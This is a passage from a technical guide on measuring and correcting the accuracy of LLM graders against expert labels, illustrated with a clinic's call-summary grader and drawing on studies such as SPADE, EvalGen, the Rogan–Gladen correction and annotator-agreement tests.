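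These numbers are close to a real case. In their offline test, Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen 16 graded outputs per task to choose its validators, then tested those validators on all the outputs. The medical task had 84 outputs, and the chosen validators caught only a third of the bad ones. The 84 included the 16 used to choose the validators, so the figure for new outputs may be slightly lower.

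Rewriting a grader's prompt by hand has the same effect as choosing among candidates. If a developer reads eight summaries the grader missed and adds a sentence to the prompt for each, the grader will probably catch those eight but may not catch the next eight. Labelled examples in the prompt also count as data used to build the grader, because the prompt includes their answers. At the clinic, summaries of calls from the same patient belong on the same side of the split, because a grader tuned on one has an advantage on the others.

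*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tests a grader on labels held out from development. The researchers labelled 540 outputs to tune the grader's prompt and held out another 108 for an additional test, with the same mix of models and languages in both sets. While labelling, they could not see an initial grader's scores or which model had written each output. They tuned the prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then compared five graders on both sets and chose Kimi K3 for its balance of agreement and cost. Choosing the grader partly on the held-out set slightly inflates its measured agreement there, but far less than tuning the prompt on that set would.

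*Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends a "final exam" on 15 to 20 fresh expert labels. This test can reveal a badly overfitted grader, but it is much too small to establish coverage. If a fifth of the outputs are bad, 20 labels contain about four bad ones, and a grader that catches all four could have a true coverage of only 0.51. For toxic content, the guide advises aiming for 100 percent coverage, which no test of that size could confirm.

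### Correcting a reported failure rate

Once the clinic knows the grader's error rates, it can use them to correct what the grader reports about new summaries. Suppose the grader fails 30 percent of 1,000 new ones. If *t* is the true share of bad summaries, then

reported rate = coverage × *t* + false failure rate × (1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (reported rate − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage − false failure rate) = (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.40.

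So the grader fails 30 percent of the summaries, but the best estimate is that 40 percent are bad. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the first 100 summaries, the grader failed the correct number, 20, because its eight misses and eight false failures cancelled out. With these error rates, the errors cancel out only when 20 percent of the summaries are bad. The grader fails too few when the share is higher and too many when it is lower.

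The corrected figure needs an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the new sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one. With *r* for the reported rate, *n* for the number of new outputs, and C and F for coverage and the false failure rate, the variance is approximately

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *t*² C(1 − C)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² F(1 − F)/*m*₂] ÷ (C − F)²,

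where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people have labelled. With their adjustments for small samples, the clinic's interval runs from about 23 to 62 percent. Roughly three quarters of the variance comes from having only 20 labelled bad summaries. Grading a million new summaries instead of 1,000 would make the interval only about two points narrower.

To get the most from a fixed number of labels, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind, estimating the error rates, and then labelling more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty. For the clinic's grader, this means labelling nearly as many bad summaries as good ones. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. That example is favourable because the corrected estimate is 0 and the interval can't extend below it. With the same grader and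 a true rate of 50 percent, 200 labels would give an interval about 0.18 wide.

#### When it is better to ask the nurse

The nurse could instead label 100 of the new summaries and ignore the grader. If 40 were bad, the interval would be 31 to 50 percent, much narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader does better than this approach with the same number of labels. If the grader is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it has to be right at least 85 percent of the time on each, and even then it helps only when the true rate is near 50 percent. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

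The advantage of the correction is that the clinic can reuse its old labels every month. If the nurse is going to label some of the new summaries anyway, prediction-powered inference uses both sources. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes one version as

estimate = human rate on the labelled outputs + λ × (grader's rate on all new outputs − grader's rate on the labelled outputs).

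The statistician chooses λ to reduce the variance, and with a λ of 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. Suppose the nurse finds 40 bad summaries among 100 new ones, and the grader fails 32 of the same 100 but 30 percent of the whole batch. The labelled sample was probably a little worse than the batch, so the method lowers the estimate slightly below 40 percent. The method works badly with old labels because the labelled outputs need to resemble the new ones. With λ = 1 and the clinic's first 100 summaries, it would give 0.20 + (0.30 − 0.20) = 30 percent instead of 40.

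#### The assumption that error rates carry over

The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old labels only if coverage and the false failure rate stay the same, though the share of bad outputs may change. For example, a new prompt might remove the obvious mistakes from the clinic's summaries but leave the subtle ones, lowering coverage from 0.60 to 0.40. If the grader then failed 30 percent of the summaries, 67 percent would actually be bad, but the correction based on the old labels would still give 40 percent.

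Fiedler tested the assumption with exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two graders assessed answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, Youden's *J* for the grader Mistral Large was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, a difference that could be due to chance. In biology, it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies every error in the rates. In biology, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *J* for each model and checking whether it differs before sharing labels between them. The clinic would need to label some new summaries whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

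The rates can also hide differences between faults. A grader with a coverage of 0.60 could catch every missing field but no wrong doses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that monitored an AI agent handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper argues that a failure rate near zero from such a grader gives no information about the true rate. This is right for faults that the grader never catches, however common they are. It would be too strong for a grader with the same low coverage of every fault, because that grader would still catch some cases in a large sample.

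*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, is a good example of how to report a grader's accuracy. GPT-5.4 judged whether two review comments made the same point. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The researchers used these error rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and calculated intervals by resampling both the 82 papers and the error rates. They stated that the correction assumes constant error rates across all the pairs. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) allows for some misses even when the labelled outputs contained none, because a small sample can contain no misses by chance even if coverage is imperfect.

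### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures has a natural pass mark, because experts don't agree perfectly with each other either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the grader with individual people. Their test needs at least three annotators and, depending on the task, 50 to 100 outputs. With three nurses it works as follows:

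1. Set aside nurse A. For each summary, calculate the share of the other two nurses who agree with A, and the share who agree with the grader.
2. Count how often the grader does at least as well as A, and how often A does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of summaries gives two "advantage probabilities", one for the grader and one for A.
3. Test whether the grader's probability is higher than A's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the grader is, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They use a paired t-test, or a test without the normality assumption if there are fewer than 30 outputs.
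4. Repeat this for nurses B and C, and adjust the results for having run several related tests (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure).
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of nurses against whom the grader won. If it is at least 0.5, the grader passes. With three nurses, it has to win against two.

Suppose the grader and nurse A tie on 80 of 100 summaries, the grader is closer to the other nurses on 8, and A is closer on 12. The grader's advantage probability is 0.88 and A's is 0.92. With ε = 0.2, the grader wins comfortably, although it did slightly worse than A. With ε = 0.1, the difference is no longer significant and the grader does not win. Because the choice of ε can decide the result, the clinic should choose it before seeing the data.

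The basic test has a more serious weakness when bad outputs are rare. Suppose three nurses agree that five of 100 summaries are bad, and the grader marks all 100 as good. It ties with each nurse on 95 summaries and loses on five. That difference of 0.05 is well within the allowance of 0.2, so the grader passes the test without catching any bad summaries. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, and the clinic would need it, or at least a separate check of coverage.

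They ran the basic test with six models on ten datasets. On eight of the datasets, at least one model passed without examples in the prompt. With other ways of prompting, the count was nine. Results also varied within tasks. When models assessed images of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so the results are only weak evidence about current graders.

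*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is a successor that covers newer models. The older test assumes that the same people label every output, which is difficult with a rota of busy nurses. The new one needs only three or more labels per output, from anyone. Its program repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs and three labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the grader's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The grader passes if the samples show, at the 5 percent significance level, that the replacement raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than a tenth.

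This version would detect a grader that passes everything. If the three nurses agree completely, alpha is 1, and replacing one nurse's label on each summary with the grader's lowers it to about 0.48. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35 percent of the 201 combinations tested, and in 47 percent when each used its best prompt. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. Both tests reward closeness to the other annotators, so a grader that is right where most of them are wrong will look worse than they do.

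### Agreement among graders

Comparing a grader with other graders is cheaper than comparing it with people, but graders can agree because they all miss the same errors. Even five models from different companies will all pass a dangerous summary if none of them checks the medicines against the patient's allergies.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, distinguished between the two possibilities using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored each answer. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

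| Criterion | Two graders | A grader and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On the first two criteria, the graders agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 and 66 percent as well as two people agreed with each other. On task quality, which covers requirements that a reader can verify, the figure was 88 percent. Measuring only the agreement among graders would have missed this difference.

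The paper's title refers to a way of picturing these results in which each rater's scores form an arrow, and the correlation between two raters is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. An angle of 0° means perfect correlation and 90° means none. To compare graders with people fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues set one person aside and measured both that person and each grader against the average of the other two. An average of several people is less noisy than one person, and so easier to match. Correlating the graders with the average of all three people raises their correlation for task quality from 0.42 to 0.52, which would wrongly place it above the correlation of 0.47 between two people.

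Averaging several graders removes their individual errors but not the ones they share. A panel therefore closes much of the gap between one grader and one person, but adding more graders of the same kind soon stops helping. For linguistic acceptability, one grader was on average 75.4° from the human reference, the average of five was 67.6° away, and the held-out person was 64.4° away. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar graders gives 66.5°. For hallucinations, the same extrapolation ends less than one degree from the human level. On task quality, two graders were enough to do better than one person.

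Other studies have measured the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine graders. For *k* graders, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation), which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

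Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to make graders score more like people, using answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Training three open models on human ratings made them use a wider range of scores, as people do, but hardly changed which answers they scored higher. The best result was a correlation of 0.184 with human scores, from one of the trained models, Sarvam-M, when its prompt also contained examples that people had rated. The three untrained models averaged 0.081, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.123.

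Rescaling a trained grader's scores to fit human ratings never reached that level. With fewer than about 40 rated answers, the rescaled scores were indistinguishable from scores unrelated to the human ones. This is unsurprising because stretching or shifting a grader's scores on a criterion does not correct a mistaken ranking. The rated examples were more useful, but the researchers tried this combination on only one model, and a correlation of 0.184 accounts for just over 3 percent of the variation in human scores. The health data merged the ratings of 15 people without recording who gave which, so nobody can tell how closely the raters agreed with each other.

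## How the wording of a criterion affects grading

When the clinic's grader and its nurse disagree on a criterion, the easiest thing to change is the criterion's wording. Benchmark papers give much the same advice on how to word criteria, but only some of it is based on experiments, and the results often depend on which model does the grading.

### The usual rules, and a rewrite

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, gave typical instructions to the native speakers who wrote their rubrics. Each criterion must test one thing, so the writers split any criterion that joins two conditions with "and". No two criteria may penalise the same error, and an answer that meets all of them must be a good answer. Each criterion must also contain the facts needed to grade it. For example, "Mentions the capital of Canada"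 becomes "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa", and a criterion that accepts any 2023 Nobel laureate in physics lists all three names. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a reasoning benchmark from Meta, set similar rules for their experts. Other common advice is to ask for yes-or-no verdicts, give examples of a pass and a fail, and grade each criterion in a separate call.

Suppose the clinic's rubric contains this criterion:

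"The medicines field is accurate, complete and suitably detailed."

If the grader answers no, the developer can't tell whether a drug is missing, a dose is wrong or the field is too long. The grader also has to guess how much detail is suitable. After asking the nurse what they check, the developer might replace the sentence with three criteria:

1. "The medicines field names every medicine that the doctor started, changed or stopped on the call."
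2. "The field names no other medicines."
3. "Wherever the doctor stated a dose, the field gives the same dose."

The first criterion could include an example: if the doctor told the patient to stop ibuprofen and take paracetamol, "Ibuprofen stopped, paracetamol started" passes and "Paracetamol started" fails. The correct drugs vary by call and can be found in the transcript, so the criteria only have to state what is the same for every call, such as the clinic's definition of personal information.

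Abdoli and colleagues found that all five graders' scores were further from the experts' on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. They attribute this to criteria that rely on a native speaker's unstated knowledge, such as "Uses authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing". That is plausible, but they have not yet directly compared these criteria with ones that don't rely on such knowledge, and only one expert scored each answer. They also did not compare rubrics that follow their rules with rubrics that break them.

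### Separate calls, context and examples

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the rules with two older graders, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. It used two sets of human scores that other researchers had collected. One set covers school essays from three writing tasks, scored on 13 traits in all, such as organisation and word choice. The other covers 50 instructions with five model outputs each. Three experts answered yes-or-no questions about every output and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5.

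The graders received the criteria all in one call, in separate calls, or in separate calls with more context and three scored examples (one high, one medium and one low). The table shows how similarly each grader's scores and the human scores rank the items, measured by Kendall's tau. The essay figures are averages over the 13 traits.

| | One call for all criteria | Separate calls | Separate calls, context and examples |
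|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, essays | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Llama, essays | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4o, instructions | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama, instructions | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Huynh and colleagues found that adding context and examples to the criteria raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 essay traits. The interval for each gain, which they calculated by drawing repeated random samples from the data (bootstrapping), excluded zero. Agreement on word choice, measured by tau, rose from 0.452 to 0.554. The same edit lowered Llama's tau for word choice from 0.547 to 0.507. It also significantly lowered Llama's agreement on organisation and sentence fluency, and raised it on only two traits. Because the same edit can improve one grader's agreement and reduce another's, the clinic should test its wording again whenever it changes the grader.

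The examples made no significant difference on the yes-or-no questions about instructions. Those examples came with different questions from the one the grader had to answer, whereas each example in the essay task answered the same writing task as the essay under review and came with scores on the same traits. The clinic is better placed to use examples, because it applies the same criteria to every summary and can show examples for each criterion.

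Separate calls helped Llama on 11 of the 13 essay traits. For GPT-4o, they were significantly better on six traits and significantly worse on four. On the instruction questions, they made a very large difference for both graders, because a grader given all the questions in one call tended to answer yes to all of them.

Separate calls are usually recommended because they reduce this kind of spillover between criteria, known as the halo effect. The halo effect may not be the cause here, though. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, found no credible evidence that model graders show more halo than trained people, although it treats the question as unresolved. A long list of questions could also produce a run of yes answers because each yes makes the next one more likely. Separate calls are the remedy for the clinic in either case, but a rubric with 15 criteria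 would need 15 calls per summary instead of one.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics lower agreement. The evidence for this is weaker, because they inferred it from differences among the three writing tasks, which varied in essays, students and scoring scales as well as in rubric complexity.

#### Who writes the examples

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied examples and elaboration separately in *ResearchRubrics*. Their benchmark, from the company Scale AI, has 2,593 human-written criteria for 101 research questions, and nine annotators used them to judge 303 reports by AI systems. The people who wrote the criteria, whom the paper calls experts, were generalists with a strong background in science or engineering, working on topics familiar to them.

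Adding a few short bracketed examples to each criterion raised macro F1 between the grader's and the annotators' yes-or-no verdicts by 0.01 to 0.03. When the researchers then had a model rewrite the criteria with further qualifiers and examples, macro F1 dropped from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if half the verdicts were yes, so the elaborated criteria were barely usable.

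Sharma and colleagues suspect that the added text changed the meaning of the criteria. If a person writes "cites a relevant law" and a model expands this to "cites a relevant law, with its date, section and jurisdiction", the new criterion is more precise, but it no longer matches the requirement the annotators judged.

The gains from examples are small elsewhere too, and not every grader benefits. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark 819 criteria in students' chemistry answers. Five marked examples raised its accuracy from 78.0 to 80.7 percent, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. On their chatbot conversations, removing three examples from the prompt lowered Gemini's score by 0.6 percentage points and the small GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.7, but raised the still smaller Llama 3.1 8B's by 2.1. They ran each version only once, so differences of this size may be due to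 chance. Their tool balances the verdicts among the examples, because four passes and one fail may bias a grader toward passing outputs.

### Yes or no, or a scale

Sharma and colleagues also report that agreement with people, measured by macro F1, was about 0.2 higher with yes-or-no verdicts than with three levels (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied). They take this as a sign that partial credit introduces ambiguity, but much of the gain could come from how the scores were calculated. They obtained the yes-or-no verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes every disagreement between those two levels. Random guessing also scores lower with three levels, with a macro F1 of about 0.33 instead of 0.5 when the answers are equally common.

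*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests graders on AI agents' use of software tools, recommends the opposite. Its graders could give 0, 0.5 or 1, and converting the half points to yes or no produced a ranking of the graders that was unrelated to the original. This result has a similar flaw, because the conversion counted every half point as correct, which favoured the graders that gave the most half points. Both comparisons relabelled verdicts after the grading was done, so neither tests how a grader would answer a plain yes-or-no question.

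The evidence against long scales is better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had twelve graduate students and several models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models and students agreed most on the 0-to-5 scale. The experiment did not include yes-or-no verdicts.

Rao and Callison-Burch advise using yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and ordered levels where the gradations are meaningful. On their four ordered criteria, Gemini picked the exact level in only 38 to 58 percent of cases but was within one level in 85 to 93 percent. The clinic could therefore use levels to track how readable its summaries are from month to month. To decide whether to release a summary, it would still have to choose a lowest acceptable level, and a one-level error would then often change the decision.

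### Verdicts that follow the wording instead of the output

A grader may respond more to a criterion's wording than to the output being judged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, the study in which a grader often ignored reversed criteria, tested this with the physicians' criteria from HealthBench. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the replies. The grader was more likely to give the verdict "unmet" to longer criteria and to those containing "fail", "pass" or "not".

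This does not prove that the grader was biased, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. At the clinic, a classifier could learn that criteria about headings nearly always pass and criteria about time limits often fail, even if every verdict was correct.

A second experiment in the paper avoids the problem by keeping the criterion fixed. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one reply that met it and one that violated it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The grader got both right in 38 percent of cases. It gave both replies the same verdict in 44 percent, and in the other 18 percent it passed the bad reply and failed the good one. Random guessing would get both right at most 25 percent of the time. The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and some of the replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, so a current model would probably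 do much better. The clinic can still run the same test on each of its own criteria, using pairs of summaries that the nurse writes.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran a check of this kind on newer models and found a problem with negation. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Han and Kim invented a reply consisting only of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply, without an explanation.

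One invented reply is weak evidence, but the clinic's own criterion "contains no personal information about the patient" has the same form. The developer could instead ask "Does the summary contain personal information about the patient?" and have a program turn each yes into a fail. Similarly, for criteria that describe a fault, Abdoli and colleagues had their graders answer "Error Present" or "0" instead of pass or fail.

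### Clarifying criteria without human labels

If five graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may allow more than one reading. Han and Kim asked whether a model could find and repair such criteria from the graders' verdicts alone, which would save the experts' time. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria, so these stayed as they were.
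2. Five graders apply every clause to a fifth of the data and give reasons. The graders were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.
3. A program ranks the clauses by how often pairs of graders disagree, and selects at most five per rubric and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the disputed outputs and the graders' reasons. If there are outputs that all five graders passed and others that all five failed, it attaches up to two pairs as examples.

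Almost any edit might raise agreement, so Han and Kim added a control in which the editor rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from those not selected. The five graders then scored the remaining data under six versions of each rubric, which took 129,770 requests and cost $237. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests beforehand and used human labels only to measure the result.

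The data were news summaries scored by experts (SummEval), medical conversations judged by physicians (HealthBench) and chatbot dialogues scored by annotators (USR). The table shows how rewriting the contested clauses changed agreement, with 95 percent intervals. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among graders. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR.

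| | Among graders, compared with the original rubric | Among graders, compared with the control | With people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

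Only the two gains in agreement among graders on SummEval were significant after correction for the nine tests. These gains are good evidence that disagreement can reveal unclear clauses, since rewriting the other clauses had almost no effect. Yet the graders came no closer to the experts, though the interval is consistent with a small gain in tau, up to 0.021, or a somewhat larger loss.

On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher when the editor rewrote the control clauses than when it rewrote the contested ones. The differences were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. All three intervals include zero, though only barely for SummEval and USR.

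The experiment gives weaker evidence about the other two datasets. The procedure changed only five of the 34 HealthBench criteria, and these applied to 15 percent of the test items, so even a good rewrite could hardly have changed the total. Three of the five graders also came from the same family as the editor, which may have favoured wordings that those three interpreted the same way.

Another of the six versions helps to explain the collapse in *ResearchRubrics*. For this version, the same editor was told to reword the whole rubric in one pass without adding anything new. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. A model can apparently rephrase criteria without much harm, so the damage in *ResearchRubrics* more likely came from what the model added.

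#### Why a clearer criterion can still be wrong

Suppose a criterion in the clinic's rubric is "The medicines field lists the patient's medicines", and 20 of 100 summaries leave out a drug that the doctor told the patient to stop. Three graders pass those 20 because the patient no longer takes the drug, and the other two fail them. All five graders and the nurse agree on the remaining 80. On the disputed summaries, four of the ten possible pairs of graders agree, so average agreement between two graders is 88 percent across all 100. The nurse wants stopped drugs in the field, because otherwise a colleague might renew the prescription. The nurse therefore agrees with two of the five graders on the disputed summaries, and average agreement with the nurse is also 88 percent.

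The editor sees the dispute and writes, "The medicines field lists every medicine that the patient should take after the call." This wording is clear, and all five graders now pass the 20 summaries. Their agreement with each other rises to 100 percent, but their agreement with the nurse falls to 80 percent. If the editor had instead added "and every medicine that the doctor stopped", both figures would be 100 percent. The graders' verdicts and reasons show that two readings exist, but not which one the nurse holds.

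The procedure also can't find a clause that every grader misreads in the same way, because the graders don't disagree about it. Patel and colleagues' practice of rewriting criteria that repeatedly drew low confidence from graders can miss such a clause too, since a grader can be confident and wrong.

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean. For the clinic, this could take very little work: the developer shows the nurse one disputed summary and asks whether a stopped drug belongs in the field.

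### What is lost when a judgment is split

Most of the design rules assume that a judgment can be divided into parts without losing anything. *Prosa*, a Portuguese-language benchmark (Malaquias et al., 2026), argues for dividing judgments because a single score forces the grader to weigh many things at once and hides the grader's reasons. It builds on an earlier method that repeatedly splits broad criteria and removes overlaps, and whose developers reported that it made graders more accurate.

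But people's overall judgments don't always match their answers to individual questions. In Huynh and colleagues' instruction data, the same experts gave the overall scores and answered the yes-or-no questions, yet the tau between an output's overall score and its share of yes answers was only 0.534. Part of the reason may be that the share counts every question equally, while an expert may regard one failure as fatal and another as trivial. Weighting the questions can correct for that if the right weights are known.

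The model graders also agreed with people more on overall scores than on the separate questions. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.536 for the overall score and 0.464 for the questions asked in separate calls. For Llama, it was 0.470 and 0.445. In Han and Kim's experiment, presenting the SummEval rubric as a list of clauses, with no other change, lowered alpha among the graders from 0.577 to 0.556. Tau with the experts fell from 0.501 to 0.480, a difference that could be due to chance.

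A grader can also split the output instead of the criterion. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared two ways of checking an answer against reference material: claim by claim and as a whole. On ASQA, which has long answers to ambiguous questions, judging the whole answer was more accurate for all four graders, by 7 to 16 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, checking each claim was at least as accurate for all four. The correct labels came from how the researchers built the dataset, so the comparison doesn't show which method agrees more closely with an expert. It does suggest that the better method depends on the task.

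*JudgmentBench* (2026) warns that fixed criteria may miss qualities that exist only in the combination of an output's parts. For example, a call summary might correctly list "chest tightness" as the complaint and "stopped aspirin last week" under medicines. Every field passes, but a nurse who reads the two together would want the summary to mark the call as urgent. The developer can add a criterion once the nurse points this out, but nobody can write one for every such combination in advance.

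The clinic can keep the separate criteria and also ask the nurse for an overall verdict on each summary in the sample. If the nurse rejects a summary that passed every criterion, the rubric is probably missing something. If the nurse would use a summary that failed one, that criterion may be too strict or weighted too heavily.

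## Methods for fitting graders to expert judgments

A developer can correct a grader by hand, one disagreement with the nurse at a time. Programs can do part of this work by using the nurse's labels to choose among ready-made checks, give the grader examples, rewrite the rubric, or train the grader. All these methods fit the grader to the labels used to build it, so the clinic still needs its held-out labels to find out how good the grader is.

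### Choosing among candidate checks

In the simplest method, a model writes many checks and a program keeps the ones that best match the labels. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes the criteria for these checks from the history of the developer's prompt. Developers who notice a fault while trying out a prompt usually add an instruction against it, so the changes show what they want. In the paper's example, a film service uses a model to explain its recommendations. The developer asks for a concise note in the third version of the prompt, sets a limit of 100 words in the fourth, and forbids any mention of race or other sensitive attributes in the seventh. GPT-4 reads each change, lists the criteria it implies and writes Python functions to check them. Where plain code isn't enough, a function can ask a language model a yes-or-no question.

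This produces far too many checks. A fashion company's prompt with 16 versions led to 106, and a prompt for reviewing code led to five that all tested whether the review was concise. A program therefore picks a subset *F* of the candidates by solving

minimise |*F*|, subject to coverage(*F*) ≥ α and false failure rate(*F*) ≤ τ,

where |*F*| is the number of checks in the subset. This is an integer program, because each candidate is either in (1) or out (0). In the experiments, α was 0.6 and τ was 0.25, and the solver needed about a second at most.

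The limits apply to the whole subset because false failures add up. If ten checks each wrongly fail a different 5 percent of good summaries, together they wrongly fail half of the good summaries. For the fashion prompt, each of 67 checks met the 25 percent limit, but as a set they wrongly failed 88 percent of the good outputs.

When looking for the smallest subset, the solver drops any check that catches nothing in the labelled sample, so the clinic would lose its privacy check if the sample contained no leaks. A second version of SPADE therefore minimises |*F*| + |*G*|, where *G* is the set of dropped checks that no remaining check makes redundant. Dropping a check then lowers the sum only if a remaining check covers the same faults. For example, a check that the output is a list with at least two items covers a check that it is a list. SPADE uses GPT-4 to identify which checks cover others,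 and the researchers confirmed 82 percent of the overlaps it identified.

They tried both versions on nine prompts, with about 75 labelled outputs each. Keeping every check that individually met the limit gave 235 checks and an average false failure rate of 32 percent. The second version kept 168 checks and lowered the rate to 10 percent, but average coverage fell from nearly 100 to 93 percent. The first version needed only 18 checks for all nine prompts, but its coverage averaged 75 percent. The program chose the checks using these same outputs, so both versions would probably do worse on new ones.

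The result also can't be better than the candidates. In an early public version of the tool, GPT-4 turned instructions such as "avoid unrelated ideas" into code that searched the output for phrases like "unrelated".

#### EvalGen

EvalGen also chooses among candidates that GPT-4 has written, but the user edits the criteria first and grades outputs while the tool runs the candidates. To decide which output to show next, the tool estimates how likely each output *e* is to be bad:

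σ(*e*) = sum of the selectivity of every candidate that fails *e*,

where a candidate's selectivity is the share of outputs it passes. A candidate that fails everything has a selectivity of 0 and adds nothing to the score. One that passes 95 percent of outputs adds 0.95 to the score of each output it fails. (The formula printed in the paper adds up the candidates that pass the output, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.) The tool alternates between outputs with high and low scores. In a test with 16 grades per task, choosing outputs by score led to better checks than choosing them at random, which gave very uneven results.

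When the user stops grading, the tool keeps the candidate with the highest alignment score for each criterion, provided its false failure rate is below a limit, which was 20 percent in the user study. But because the user gives only one overall grade per output, the tool can keep the wrong candidate. Suppose the nurse grades 16 summaries and calls five bad, one of them because it leaks a name. A perfect privacy check fails only that summary, so its coverage is 0.2 and its alignment is 0.33. A faulty privacy check that fails three of the five bad summaries and two of the 11 good ones has an alignment of 0.69, so the tool keeps it instead. If the nurse had labelled privacy separately, the perfect check would have scored 1.

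Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on the call summaries and product descriptions mentioned earlier. EvalGen received 16 grades per task, while SPADE received the labels for all 84 summaries and 100 descriptions.

| | Summaries, EvalGen | Summaries, SPADE | Descriptions, EvalGen | Descriptions, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
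| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

SPADE used code to check the product descriptions for negative phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". EvalGen used a grader that judged whether each description was positive throughout.

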